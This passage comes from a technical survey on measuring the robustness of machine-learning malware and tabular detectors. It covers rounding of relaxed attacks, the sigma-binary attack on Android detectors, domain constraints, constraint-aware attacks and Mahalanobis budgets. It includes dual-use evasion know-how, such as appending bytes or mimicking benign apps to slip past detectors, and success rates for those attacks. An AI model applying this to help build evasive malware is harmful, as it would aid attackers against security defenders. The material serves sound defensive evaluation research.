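Even the best of these defences was not robust in every test. In *PAD*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained a version of the randomized-rounding defence on Malscan, a collection of Android apps. It kept 99.16% accuracy against the randomized-rounding attack but only 8.97% against Bit Coordinate Ascent, so testing with the first attack alone would have made the detector look almost perfectly robust.

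### The sigma-binary attack

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi set out to measure how much of the reported robustness comes from weak attack searches. They also used Malscan, with 23,196 apps from 2011 to 2018, about half malicious. They left out features that are easy to modify, such as package names, and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining features as indicators. They ran every gradient attack with full knowledge of the detector, for up to 10,000 iterations on each of the 3,104 malicious test apps.

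Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested eight detectors. One is a neural network with no defence. KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN add a second model, or an extra output class, meant to recognise altered inputs. AT-rFGSM is the randomized-rounding defence, and AT-MaxMA trains on the strongest of several attacks. PAD-SMA, from Li and colleagues, combines adversarial training with a second model that flags suspicious inputs. For most of their results, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi counted a flagged app as malicious, so a successful attack had to get past both models.

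Their first experiment changed only the rounding. They took finished attacks from two methods. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, and the attack from *σ-zero* (2024) looks for the smallest L0 change that does so. They then compared prioritized rounding with the better of the two older rounding methods. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

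| Detector | Carlini-Wagner, prioritized | Carlini-Wagner, next best | L0 attack, prioritized | L0 attack, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 100 | 49.45 | 100 | 94.88 |
| AT-rFGSM | 68.36 | 26.10 | 85.95 | 78.64 |
| AT-MaxMA | 65.37 | 37.18 | 92.56 | 81.31 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.82 | 8.25 | 79.64 | 69.91 |

This is the study's cleanest evidence, because the detectors and the relaxed attacks stayed the same. An undefended network appears to stop half of all Carlini-Wagner attacks but actually stops none. Rounding matters less for the L0 attack, and the first example helps explain why. An attack that minimises L2 tends to make many small changes rather than a few large ones and stops close to the decision boundary, so rounding easily undoes it.

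Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then built their own attack, σ-binary, which takes the final flips into account from the start. It tries to minimise the Hamming distance from the original vector. That count has no useful gradient, so they borrowed a smooth substitute from *σ-zero*:

$$\tilde d_H = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

The constant $\sigma$ is a small positive number. An unchanged indicator contributes 0, and any sizeable change contributes nearly 1. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the total is 9.95 for the ten indicators at 0.45 and 5.00 for five full flips, so the substitute ranks the five flips as the smaller change. L1 and L2 both rank the ten fractions as smaller, at 4.5 against 5 in L1 and 1.42 against 2.24 in L2. Because a change of 0.45 contributes almost as much as a full flip, the substitute favours fewer changes but does little to make each one a whole number,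 so the values still have to be rounded.

In each iteration, the attack takes a gradient step, clips the values to their allowed ranges and sets the smallest changes to zero. It then applies prioritized rounding and saves the result if it evades both models with fewer flips than the best so far. Once the relaxed search converges, the attack also varies how far past the decision boundary it aims, because the best fractional solution may not be near the best valid one.

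The next table gives the percentage of malicious apps that σ-binary got past each detector, with the median number of flips in successful attacks.

| Detector | 10 or fewer flips | 50 or fewer flips | No limit | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| KDE | 93.07 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| DLA | 91.20 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| DNN+ | 97.45 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
| ICNN | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 |
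| AT-rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 |

The four detectors that only add a way to spot altered inputs did about as badly as the plain network. KDE and DLA stopped slightly more attacks at 10 flips, but all four missed every attack at 50. Adversarial training helped a lot at small budgets and very little without a limit. AT-MaxMA was clearly stronger than PAD-SMA at 10 and 50 flips but slightly weaker with no limit. Both defences also raised more false alarms, with AT-MaxMA flagging 9.61% of benign apps and PAD-SMA 10.43%, against 3.13% for the plain network.

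The PAD-SMA result is the most striking, because Li and colleagues had reported that none of 15 gradient-based attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time on Malscan, even without a limit on changes. But in their own tests, a simple mimicry attack, which uses no gradients and alters malware to resemble benign apps, succeeded about 46% of the time when it could try 30 different benign apps to imitate.

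Most of the jump from 16.55% to 94.56% seems to come from running an old attack properly rather than from the new attack. PGD with L2 steps succeeded about 4% of the time against PAD-SMA in the original test and 79.90% of the time in the new one. Li and colleagues had run it for 200 iterations, while Jafari and Shameli-Sendi allowed 10,000, tuned the settings for each detector and used prioritized rounding. Because they made these changes together, the two papers don't show how much each contributed.

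An attack also has to target the whole defence. When σ-binary ignored PAD-SMA's second model, it succeeded only 3.32% of the time.

### From altered vectors to working apps

These numbers show that PAD-SMA labels as benign many 0/1 vectors that differ from a malicious app's vector in only a few places, but not that anyone could build an app for each one. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi mention an approximate way of turning feature changes into app edits, but they limit the study to feature space and report no results for rebuilt apps. The flip counts also depend on which indicators the attack may turn off.

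Li and colleagues did rebuild apps, using three other attacks. They ran 100 random apps from each of two datasets with a tool that taps the screen at random, then checked whether the altered apps behaved like the originals. In one dataset, 80 apps passed unaltered and 65 to 68 passed after an attack. In the other, the number fell from 76 to between 58 and 65. Each attack therefore broke roughly 14% to 24% of the working apps.

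Random tapping is a lenient test because malicious code often runs in the background and doesn't respond to taps. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, argue that such tests overstate attack success. They also found that ADE, a 2020 attack, frequently breaks apps. ADE appears to be the source of the editing method Li and colleagues used. Still, Scano, Soi and colleagues' own attack achieved high evasion rates while passing stricter tests that compare each app's logs and system calls before and after the edits.

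If a quarter of the apps behind the σ-binary result broke, the success rate would fall from 94.56% to about 71%, still far above 16.55%. This estimate is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes that every flip has a matching edit and that no edit changes other features. The safest reading is that the σ-binary result disproves PAD-SMA's robustness in feature space but does not measure its robustness to real apps.

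### Training on values no file can have

A weak search gives a wrong measurement of the detector's robustness but doesn't change the detector, so someone else can test it later with a better attack. If researchers also use relaxed attacks for adversarial training, the problem also affects the detector's weights.

Suppose a developer trains the ten-indicator detector to withstand an L-infinity budget of 0.45. No flip fits within that budget, so the original is the only valid vector in the region. Training must still keep the score at 0 or above when all ten indicators are at 0.45. If the starting score stays at 1.2, each weight has to shrink from 0.3 to 0.267. The detector now passes the relaxed test, but the attacker still needs only five real flips, as before, to bring the score below 0, now to −0.13. The smaller weights also make the ten indicators count for less when they appear in benign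 files.

A larger budget does protect against real flips, but it forces the detector's weights to be smaller than necessary. An L2 budget of 2.24 covers every combination of five flips. It also covers a vector with all ten indicators at 0.71, which no file can produce and which lowers the score more than any five flips can. The detector can withstand that vector only if each weight shrinks to 0.17, although 0.24 would be enough to stop five flips. The smaller weights make each indicator weaker evidence when the detector scores real files.

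The practical effect is less clear. Li and colleagues rounded the candidate vectors when choosing between attacks during training, because early experiments showed that this improved robustness. But they deliberately trained PAD-SMA's second model on fractional vectors so that it would treat them as anomalies. A model trained this way can learn that a value of 0.45 in an indicator is a sign of tampering, but this doesn't help against an attacker who has to submit an app, because a real app's indicators are always 0 or 1. Fractional training did not ruin PAD-SMA, however, which had the lowest unlimited success rate of the eight detectors.

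Removing fractional values is also not enough to make adversarial training work. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that training a malware detector on PGD vectors did not noticeably protect it against an attack that edits real files, even with four times the budget. Training on vectors that obeyed domain constraints failed as well. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a network with Bit Coordinate Ascent, using only valid vectors, and other attacks still evaded it almost every time.

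### Counts and tree thresholds

Rounding a count is usually harmless, because a step of 1 is small compared with the count's range. If 200 extra imports lower the score by 0.3, each import lowers it by 0.0015, and rounding to the nearest whole number changes the score by at most 0.00075. Rounding an indicator with a weight of −0.3 can change the score by as much as 0.15. Some features that look continuous are counts with very small steps. For example, the byte shares of a 33,334-byte file change in steps of about 0.00003.

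*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a general bound on the cost of rounding. The work is about attackers who corrupt training data by choosing whole-number weights for data points, but the inequality holds for any smooth function $F$ that the attacker wants to make small. If $w$ is the fractional solution and $\hat w$ the rounded one, then

$$F(\hat w) - F(w) \le \nabla F(w)^\top(\hat w - w) + \frac{\xi}{2}\,\lVert \hat w - w\rVert_2^2,$$

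where $\xi$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The first term is the cost that the slope predicts, and the second allows for curvature. In the ten-indicator example there is no curvature, and the first term is $10 \times 0.3 \times 0.45 = 1.35$, exactly the difference between −0.15 and 1.2. The bound needs a smooth function, so it doesn't directly cover networks built from ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly at zero.

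The same bound shows that counts can cause problems when small losses add up over many features. Suppose PGD spreads an L2 budget of 5 evenly over EMBER's 1,280 hashed import bins, in raw units. Each bin moves by 0.14. Together these changes might be enough to change the label, but each one rounds to zero. The attack then fails for the same reason as in the ten-indicator example, although an attacker with that budget could add 25 functions that land in different bins. Counts that are normally 0 or 1 also behave like indicators.

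Perturbed counts have to be rounded in raw units. The transformation $\log(1+x)$ maps 41 imports to 3.74. Raising that by 0.5 gives 4.24, which corresponds to 68.2 imports and rounds to 68. Rounding the transformed value instead would give 4, which corresponds to 53.6 imports and is not a valid count. Standardised indicators also have to be rounded in raw units, because their two valid values after standardisation are almost never 0 and 1.

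Decision trees avoid some of these problems and create others. If a tree has a threshold at 40.5 imports, every count from 41 up to the next threshold leads to the same result, so searching between whole numbers gains nothing. If all thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring whole numbers, rounding a fractional count to the nearest whole number never changes the tree's output. With a threshold at exactly 41, rounding can change the output, because 41.2 is above the threshold but rounds to 41, which is not.

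The gradient of a tree is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist. PGD applied directly to a tree ensemble therefore never changes the input, and the detector appears perfectly robust only because PGD has no gradient to follow. A sensible search tries one whole number from each interval the thresholds create. A count with three thresholds has four values to try, and 20 such counts have about 1.1 trillion combinations. An evaluator therefore needs either a heuristic search, which can miss evasions, or a certificate that covers all the combinations at once.

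## Ruling out feature vectors that no program produces

Rounding turns an altered vector's indicators into 0s and 1s and its counts into whole numbers, but the vector can still describe an impossible file. For example, it might have 45 import indicators set to 1 and an import count of 41. Domain constraints are rules that every vector extracted from a real file obeys, and evaluators can use them to reject such vectors.

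### Kinds of constraint

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) sorts constraints into four kinds: type, range, immutability and relations between features. One-hot structure is worth listing separately because attacks break it easily.

| Kind | Malware example | A change it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The import count is a whole number | 41 imports become 40.3 |
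| Range | Each byte share lies between 0 and 1 | The share of zero bytes falls to −0.1 |
| One-hot structure | A file has exactly one target machine type | A file is for both Intel and ARM |
| Relation | The import indicators set to 1 cannot exceed the import count | 45 indicators are on, but the count is 41 |
| Immutability | The attacker cannot change the machine type | An Intel program becomes an ARM program |

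The relation is an inequality because the indicators cover a fixed list of functions, and a program may import others.

Unlike the other rules, which apply to files in general, immutability depends on what the attacker can change. A vector changed to indicate ARM could belong to a real file, since ARM programs exist, but this attacker cannot make such a file from this malware.

Simonetto and colleagues write all these rules in one small language. A rule compares two numeric expressions or requires a feature to take one of several listed values. Rules can be combined with "and" and "or". For example, "if the signer issued the certificate to itself, the file has a signature" becomes "self-issued = 0 or signature = 1". Expressions can use constants, current feature values and the file's original values, so rules can also restrict how a file changes, such as "the import count must not fall".

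### One edit to the byte histogram

Appending 100,000 zero bytes to a 100,000-byte file in which 20% of the bytes are zero raises their share to 60%, or 120,000 out of 200,000. The share of every other byte value halves, because its count stays the same while the file doubles in length.

The entropy of the whole file changes too. It is $-\sum_j h_j \log_2 h_j$ bits per byte, where $h_j$ is the share of byte value $j$. If the 255 nonzero values are equally common, the entropy falls from 7.12 to 4.17.

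In general, appending $m$ zero bytes to a file of $n$ bytes gives

$$h_0' = \frac{n h_0 + m}{n+m}, \qquad h_j' = \frac{n}{n+m}\,h_j \quad (j \neq 0).$$

The attacker chooses one number, $m$, which determines all 256 shares, the file size and the entropy. A norm ball does not enforce these relationships. The edit above changes the histogram by 0.401 in L2, and a ball of that radius also contains a vector in which the zero share rises to 60% and nothing else changes. No file can produce that vector, because its shares add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

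Requiring the shares to sum to one removes that vector but still allows many changes that appending zeros cannot make. A tighter rule says that an attacker who only adds bytes can never reduce the number of any byte value:

$$n' h_j' \ge n h_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

This rule prevents the easy mistake of using each histogram entry's original value as its lower bound when the attacker can only add bytes. Adding bytes can only raise the counts, but it can move the shares in either direction. For example, appending 100,000 nonzero bytes to a 100,000-byte file cuts the share of zero bytes from 20% to 10%.

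### Side effects and the missing inverse

Pierazzi and colleagues describe what happens when an attacker starts from a desired change $\delta^*$ and tries to build a file that has it. The edited file $z'$ has the vector

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta^* + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ collects the side-effect features, the entries that change only because the file has to remain a valid and working program. In the histogram example, $\delta^*$ might be "raise the zero share by 40 percentage points". The fall in the other shares, the larger size and the lower entropy then all belong to $\eta$.

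Side effects can determine whether an attack works. Suppose the file scores 0.6, a score below 0 means benign, and each 10-point rise in the zero share lowers the score by 0.2. The desired change alone would bring the score to −0.2. If the doubled file size raises the score by 0.3, the real file scores 0.1 and the detector still flags it. If it lowers the score by 0.3 instead, the file evades detection by a wider margin than planned.

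The side effects are also hard to predict in software. Adding a call to a system function may require valid parameters and the code it depends on. Merging two pieces of a program can force the attacker to rename things or declare new classes. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the same added code can have different side effects in different programs.

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" compares the side-effect vector $\eta$ to the projection step in numerical optimization. The feature-space attack lands outside the set of buildable files, and the attacker has to move it back in. PGD has a formula for that move when the set is an L2 ball. Software generally has no such formula, because nobody can write the full set of requirements as equations. The set of buildable files may also consist of separate regions, so the path from the original file to an evasive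 one can run through vectors that no file has.

A malware feature extractor $\varphi$ parses, counts and hashes, so it usually has no usable inverse and is not differentiable. The attacker therefore cannot convert a chosen feature vector directly into a file, or even use gradients through $\varphi$ to find which parts of the file to change. Instead, the attacker has to edit the file, extract its features again and check the result.

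Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a file can evade the detector only if some vector satisfying the feature-space constraints $\Omega$ evades it. The existence of such a vector is not sufficient on its own. They prove that it becomes sufficient if, for every change that $\Omega$ allows, the attacker knows an edit that produces exactly that change in a working file. Image attackers come close to meeting this requirement because they can set each pixel separately, but malware authors do not.

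The necessary condition is useful to a defender because if no vector in $\Omega$ evades the detector, no file does either. The defender can conclude this only if $\Omega$ includes the feature vector of every file the attacker could make and someone has shown that no vector in $\Omega$ evades the detector. A failed PGD run doesn't show that. Making the rules for $\Omega$ too loose causes false alarms, and making them too strict can hide real evasions.

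### How an attack obeys the rules

Suppose a program imports 41 functions, 30 of them on the detector's list. If an attack turns on 15 more import indicators but leaves the total import count at 41, the vector has 45 listed imports out of 41 total, which no program can produce. Researchers have several ways to deal with such vectors, and most attacks combine them.

Masking keeps immutable features, such as the machine type, fixed by setting their gradients to zero. It does not constrain the import count, which the attacker may change.

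Projection moves the vector to the nearest point in an allowed region. This is simple for ranges, where each value is clipped, and for an L2 ball, where the change is shrunk. It is much harder when the region is defined by a large set of logical rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe two attacks that project using a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying many logical conditions at once.

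A penalty makes violations reduce the attack's objective. The attack then maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) - \sum_i \text{penalty}(x, \omega_i),$$

where each penalty is zero if the vector obeys rule $\omega_i$ and grows with the size of the violation. A natural penalty for the import rule is the excess of the indicators over the count, here 4. Its gradient pushes the indicators down and the count up. The attack can still end on an invalid vector, because a small violation may cost less than it gains in loss.

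Repair recalculates a feature from the others, which requires an equation, so the inequality "indicators cannot exceed the count" is not enough. If the attacker only adds functions from the list, each once, the new count equals the old count plus the number of added indicators. Repair uses this equation to set the count to 56.

Search tries many candidate vectors and keeps the better ones. It doesn't need gradients, so it can handle rules with jumps and either-or conditions, but it takes much longer than gradient-based methods.

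Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) uses all of these except the SAT solver. It starts with a gradient attack called CAPGD, whose steps are:

1. Start once from the original vector and once from a random point within the L2 budget, in case the original is surrounded by invalid solutions.
2. Take a gradient step on the penalized loss, with some momentum from the previous step.
3. Project the result back into the L2 ball.
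4. Repair every feature that an equation determines.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

Repair comes after projection and can push the vector back outside the ball, so the evaluation has to check the distance again afterward.

CAA first runs CAPGD, which takes less computation, and then runs MOEVA, a genetic algorithm, only on the samples where CAPGD fails. MOEVA keeps a population of altered vectors, combines and mutates them, and selects simultaneously for a wrong label, a small distance from the original and few constraint violations.

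### What constraints did to measured robustness

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on data about phishing links, credit, botnet traffic and intensive-care patients, but not on malware. They used an L2 budget of 0.5 throughout and counted any invalid output as correctly classified. CPGD, in the table below, is an earlier gradient attack that also penalizes constraint violations. The table shows the percentage of attacked-class samples that the model still labelled correctly.

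| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | Full CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.0 |
| Credit, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CPGD found almost nothing under the same rules and budget as CAPGD, so its failure reflected the weakness of the attack more than the robustness of the models. Both gradient attacks failed on the botnet data, which has 360 constraints. Even the full CAA result there depended on how long the search ran. The RLN model kept 94% accuracy after 100 generations, less than 40% after 200, and none after 1,000. TabTransformer and STG withstood the attack even after 1,000 generations.

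*Tabular Bench* compares attacks that account for feature constraints with attacks that don't. With ordinary training, the RLN phishing model kept 90.1% accuracy against the attack without constraints and 10.8% against the attack with them. On the credit data, the same type of model kept 68.3% and 0.0%, respectively.

Simonetto and colleagues discard invalid vectors and count the original sample as correctly classified, so an attack that ignores the constraints gets no credit for an evasion that breaks one. This scoring explains why the attacker succeeds more often when given more rules to obey. With perfect search that could not happen, because every valid evasion is also available to an attacker with no rules. The 90.1% mostly reflects how rarely the attack produced a valid vector by chance.

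The gap also varies between models, which can reverse their robustness ranking. On phishing data, RLN looked much more robust than STG under the constraint-blind attack (90.1% versus 59.6%), but STG was far ahead under the constraint-aware attack (58.0% versus 10.8%). After adversarial training, the gap for RLN nearly disappeared (56.6% under the blind attack and 56.2% under the aware one).

The benchmark's malware results are harder to interpret. The models' near-perfect robustness may be due not only to the small L2 budget discussed earlier but also to a search that was poor at satisfying rules that each involve thousands of features. Having only seven rules doesn't make them easy to satisfy, since one rule, "the byte shares sum to one", ties together 256 entries.

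Constraint-aware search also loses much of its speed advantage on malware. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, which supplied the benchmark's malware data, reports average times per altered sample of 0.002 seconds for PGD, 36 seconds for MOEVA and 45.3 seconds for an attack that edits real files. MOEVA took only about a fifth less time than the attack on real files, though it is more convenient because it doesn't require running live malware in an isolated machine.

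### Why an L2 limit remains

Both studies keep the norm and add the rules to it. The allowed changes are

$$\{\delta : \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ and } x+\delta \text{ satisfies } \Omega\}.$$

Simonetto and colleagues argue in the CAA paper that L2 suits both numerical and categorical features. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, arguing that L2 and L-infinity are meaningful only when all features are numeric and share a common scale. The earlier scaling examples support this view. *Tabular Bench* defends L2 more modestly, on the grounds that nobody has tested the alternatives against human judgement, so there is no clear reason to prefer one of them.

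The appeal to human judgement is weak for malware, because an analyst who suspects a file will look at its code or behaviour, not at a vector of 24,222 numbers. It makes more sense for a loan application, which a bank employee may read.

Validity rules can't replace the distance budget by themselves, because something also has to tie the altered vector to the original malware. The vector of a harmless calculator program satisfies every rule about which files can exist. If the attack may move any distance and the immutable features happen to match, it can replace the malware's vector with the calculator's. The detector then correctly labels that vector benign, but the evaluation records a successful evasion.

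L2 distance is a poor measure of which edits an attacker can make. Appending 300,000 zero bytes to the example file raises the zero share from 20% to 80%. If the model uses unscaled shares, this change exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5, even though the edit is easy and leaves the original program code in place. A rule that only allows increases in the original byte counts would permit the edit. It would also exclude the calculator, unless the calculator contained at least as many of every byte value as the original file, and even then the calculator would not be malware.

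### Staying close to the data

Another approach tests whether a vector resembles the training data instead of checking it against explicit rules. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) does this with a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each record into a latent vector of 8 or 16 numbers, depending on the dataset, and a decoder rebuilds the record from it. At each step, the attack decodes the latent vector, checks the classifier's output and adjusts the vector. It stops when the adjustments become negligible or after 300 steps.

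A decoder helps with mixed features because it chooses the most probable value for each categorical feature, which gives every output exactly one value per category. It learned from real records, so it also tends to change related features together.

He et al. count an attack as successful only if it changes the predicted label and the altered record is not a statistical outlier. On phishing data with a standard neural network, PGD changed 96.8% of labels, but every altered record was an outlier. The autoencoder attack changed 98.0% of labels, and 17.8% of those records were outliers, so about 80.6% of its attempts counted as successes.

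That comparison favours the autoencoder attack because the outlier test measures distance in the autoencoder's own latent space, and because PGD used a fixed budget of 0.5 while the autoencoder attack was designed to keep its change small. The test is also lenient as written, because it compares a distance with a cutoff meant for the squared distance. With 16 latent dimensions, the cutoff is 26.3 instead of about 5.1.

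The method depends on accurate reconstruction. On the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records, the decoder recovered about 74% of the categories, and the attack succeeded 9.4% of the time against the same type of network. PGD succeeded 89.5% of the time on that data and also had more in-distribution successes. Even on the phishing data, the decoder got 4.5% of categories wrong. With 29 categorical features, that is about 1.3 wrong values per record before the attack changes anything. A malware vector with 10,000 indicators would need a far lower error rate.

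The attack's objective still includes a norm, the squared L2 norm of the latent change. Restricting which features change is also difficult, because one latent variable can affect many of them. On census data, the attack changed 4.7 of 12 features on average, and attempts to reduce that number mostly failed.

Itzhakev and colleagues train regression models to predict dependent features from the ones that influence them, and update the dependent features whenever the attack changes an influencing one. They also compare each altered record with normal records of its predicted class instead of with the whole dataset. For malware, this would mean checking whether an altered file that the classifier labels benign resembles real benign files.

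None of these experiments used malware, and the idea has two weaknesses when applied to it. First, malware does not have to look typical. The file with 60% zero bytes may be unusual, but it exists, and the detector has to label it. An attacker has a reason to avoid unusual files only if a component of the deployed system flags them. That component is then part of the defence, and the attack should target it directly.

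A feature vector can be likely under a model of real programs and still match no file. A decoder can produce a vector with 42 import indicators set but an import count of 41, or with byte shares that sum to 1.002, even when that vector is close to those of thousands of real programs. A regression model can make the opposite mistake and exclude a vector that a real file could have. If larger programs usually import more functions, the model will raise the import count whenever the attack increases the file size. But appending zeros makes a file larger without adding imports, and Windows does not require larger files to import more functions.

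### Where the rules come from

The feature extractor's own code is the safest source of constraints. For example, byte shares sum to one because the code divides by the total, and this holds however unusual the file is. The main source of error is arithmetic precision, so a check needs a small tolerance, which *Tabular Bench* includes.

File-format specifications are a less reliable guide to which feature vectors are possible, because real files often break them. EMBER2024's feature vector has 88 entries for parser errors and warnings, which would be useless if every program followed the format. A rule taken from the specification may exclude malformed files that Windows still runs, which makes the detector look more robust than it is.

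Experts can supply rules that no document states. For the botnet data in *Tabular Bench*, one set of rules prevents the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and another limits packets to 1,500 bytes. Experts can forget a rule, which lets impossible vectors through. They can also underestimate the attacker. It is reasonable to treat the machine type as immutable if the attacker has only the finished program, but the malware's author may be able to recompile it for another processor.

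Rules learned from data are the easiest to produce but the riskiest to use for malware. For the credit data, Simonetto and colleagues set each feature's range from the minimum and maximum in the training set. The same method would rule out a program with 10,001 imports if no training file had more than 10,000. CaFA, one of the SAT-based attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues describe, mines the data for combinations of values that should not occur together. Some of these combinations are impossible, but others are merely absent from the sample, and a malware author looking for something the detector has never seen would want those.

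Testing the rules on real files can reveal any that are too strict. Every vector extracted from a real file must satisfy the rules about which files can exist, so a single violation beyond rounding error shows that a rule is wrong. The test should include malware newer than the training set, where unfamiliar combinations of feature values are more likely. It can't reveal missing rules, because real files satisfy those too.

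It is hard to write a complete set of rules. For example, a vector with 41 imports and a zero-byte share of 1 has byte shares that sum to one, and it can satisfy every rule about files in the table at the start of this section. No Windows program matches it, because these files begin with the letters M and Z, so at least two of their bytes are not zero. Adding rules for those letters and the rest of the header would still not fully describe a working program. *On The Empirical Effectiveness* notes that unless the constraints capture the domain exactly, some vectors that satisfy them cannot exist.

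Even an exact description of all possible files would still include the calculator's vector. To show that a vector belongs to a working version of the original malware, someone has to produce the file using edits the attacker can make, check that it still does the same harm, and run the feature extractor on it again.

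## Weighting each change by feature statistics or attacker cost

Domain constraints exclude impossible vectors but don't limit how far an attack may move among the possible ones. Most studies set that limit with an L2 norm that gives every scaled feature the same weight. Some researchers instead base the weights on statistics of the data, and others on how much effort each change would take the attacker. These approaches can give the same edit very different weights. For example, appending bytes to a program may produce a combination of features that is rare in the data but take the attacker almost no effort.

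### Weights from feature statistics

Erdemir and colleagues multiply the change by a matrix $\Omega$ before measuring it, so the attack has to satisfy

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

If $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary Lp budget. Other matrices stretch the allowed region in some directions and shrink it in others. Two standardised features, file size and the number of imported functions, can illustrate this, with a change written as (size, imports).

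A diagonal matrix gives each feature its own weight. Erdemir and colleagues measured how informative each feature is by either its Pearson correlation with the label or its Shapley value, which measures how much it contributes to the model's output. They set the weights using the inverses of these values, so a more informative feature gets a smaller weight and can move further. Suppose the correlation with the malware label is 0.1 for size and 0.5 for imports. The inverses are 10 and 2, and dividing both by the length of the vector (10, 2) gives weights of 0.98 and 0.20. A budget of 1 then lets size move by about one standard deviation, or imports by about five. This is reasonable for training, because it allows the largest changes to the features the detector relies on most. It describes an attacker poorly, because a strong correlation with malware doesn't make a feature easy to change.

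A mask lets the attack change some features and not others. If the attacker can only append bytes, for example, the mask allows changes to size but not to imports. Erdemir and colleagues write the mask as an identity matrix with zeros for the protected features. Read literally as a weight, a zero would put no penalty on changing those features, so the code has to block those changes separately.

Mahalanobis distance also takes correlations between features into account. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the data, the size of a change is $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$. If size and imports have a correlation of 0.8, then

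$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Change (size, imports) | Euclidean | Pearson weights | Mahalanobis | Mask that protects imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.67 | Allowed |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.20 | 1.67 | Forbidden |
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.05 | Forbidden |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 3.16 | Forbidden |

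Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a change is, not how hard it is to make. Raising size and imports together is a fairly small change under this distance, because larger programs usually import more. Raising size while lowering imports is three times as large. Raising size alone is also a larger change than raising both, which is backwards for an attacker who appends bytes. Appending bytes raises size in one easy edit, while raising imports too takes extra work.

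### Which changes count as consistent

Erdemir and colleagues justify the Mahalanobis budget with a property called $\gamma$-consistency. A point is $\gamma$-consistent if a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$ has a density of at least $\gamma$ there. For a change $\delta$ in $d$ features, the log density is

$$\log f(\delta) = C - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta, \qquad C = -\log\!\big((2\pi)^{d/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}\big).$$

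Requiring $f(\delta) \ge \gamma$ and rearranging gives

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta} \;\le\; \sqrt{2C - 2\log\gamma}.$$

So a Mahalanobis budget of $\epsilon$ allows exactly the changes whose density is at least $e^{C - \epsilon^2/2}$. In the two-feature example, $C$ is −1.33, so the density peaks at 0.265 and a budget of 1 sets the cutoff at 0.161. The change (1, 1) falls just below this cutoff, while (1, −1) falls far below it, with a density of 0.0018.

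The algebra is correct, but it applies the density to the change $\delta$ rather than to the altered file $x + \delta$. Suppose a file starts at (2, 2), two standard deviations above average on both features. Moving it by (0.9, 0.9) or by (−0.9, −0.9) gives the same Mahalanobis length, 0.95, so both changes are equally consistent. But the same Gaussian gives the altered file at (1.1, 1.1) about 55 times the density of the one at (2.9, 2.9).

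Erdemir and colleagues also compared the average squared Mahalanobis length of 1,660 altered samples in a spam dataset. It was 2.1 for ordinary L2 attacks and 1.28 for attacks under the Mahalanobis budget. They take the lower figure as evidence that the Mahalanobis attacks are more realistic, but this reasoning is close to circular because those attacks had to keep that length small.

### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

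The consistency argument requires Gaussian data, as Erdemir and colleagues acknowledge, and binary indicators are far from Gaussian. If 1% of files have an indicator, flipping it is a change of about 10 standard deviations. Under a Gaussian distribution, that flip has about $10^{-22}$ times the density of no change, even though one file in a hundred has the feature. A change of 0.3 has a far higher density than the flip, but it is impossible because an indicator can only be 0 or 1.

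EMBER's byte shares sum to one in every file, so their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has no inverse, which Mahalanobis distance requires. A pseudo-inverse, the usual substitute, gives zero weight to the direction that changes the sum, so an impossible change in that direction adds nothing to the distance. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ instead makes the distance for the same change extremely large. An evaluator who uses Mahalanobis distance on EMBER should therefore report which fix the code applies.

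Reweighting with $\Omega$ changes the shape of the allowed region, but the region still includes fractional values for integer features. In the spam experiment, Erdemir and colleagues treated all 31 features as continuous, although 14 were integers. In a credit experiment, they dropped the categorical features with no natural order and treated the remaining 12 features as continuous.

### Results on PDFs and Windows files

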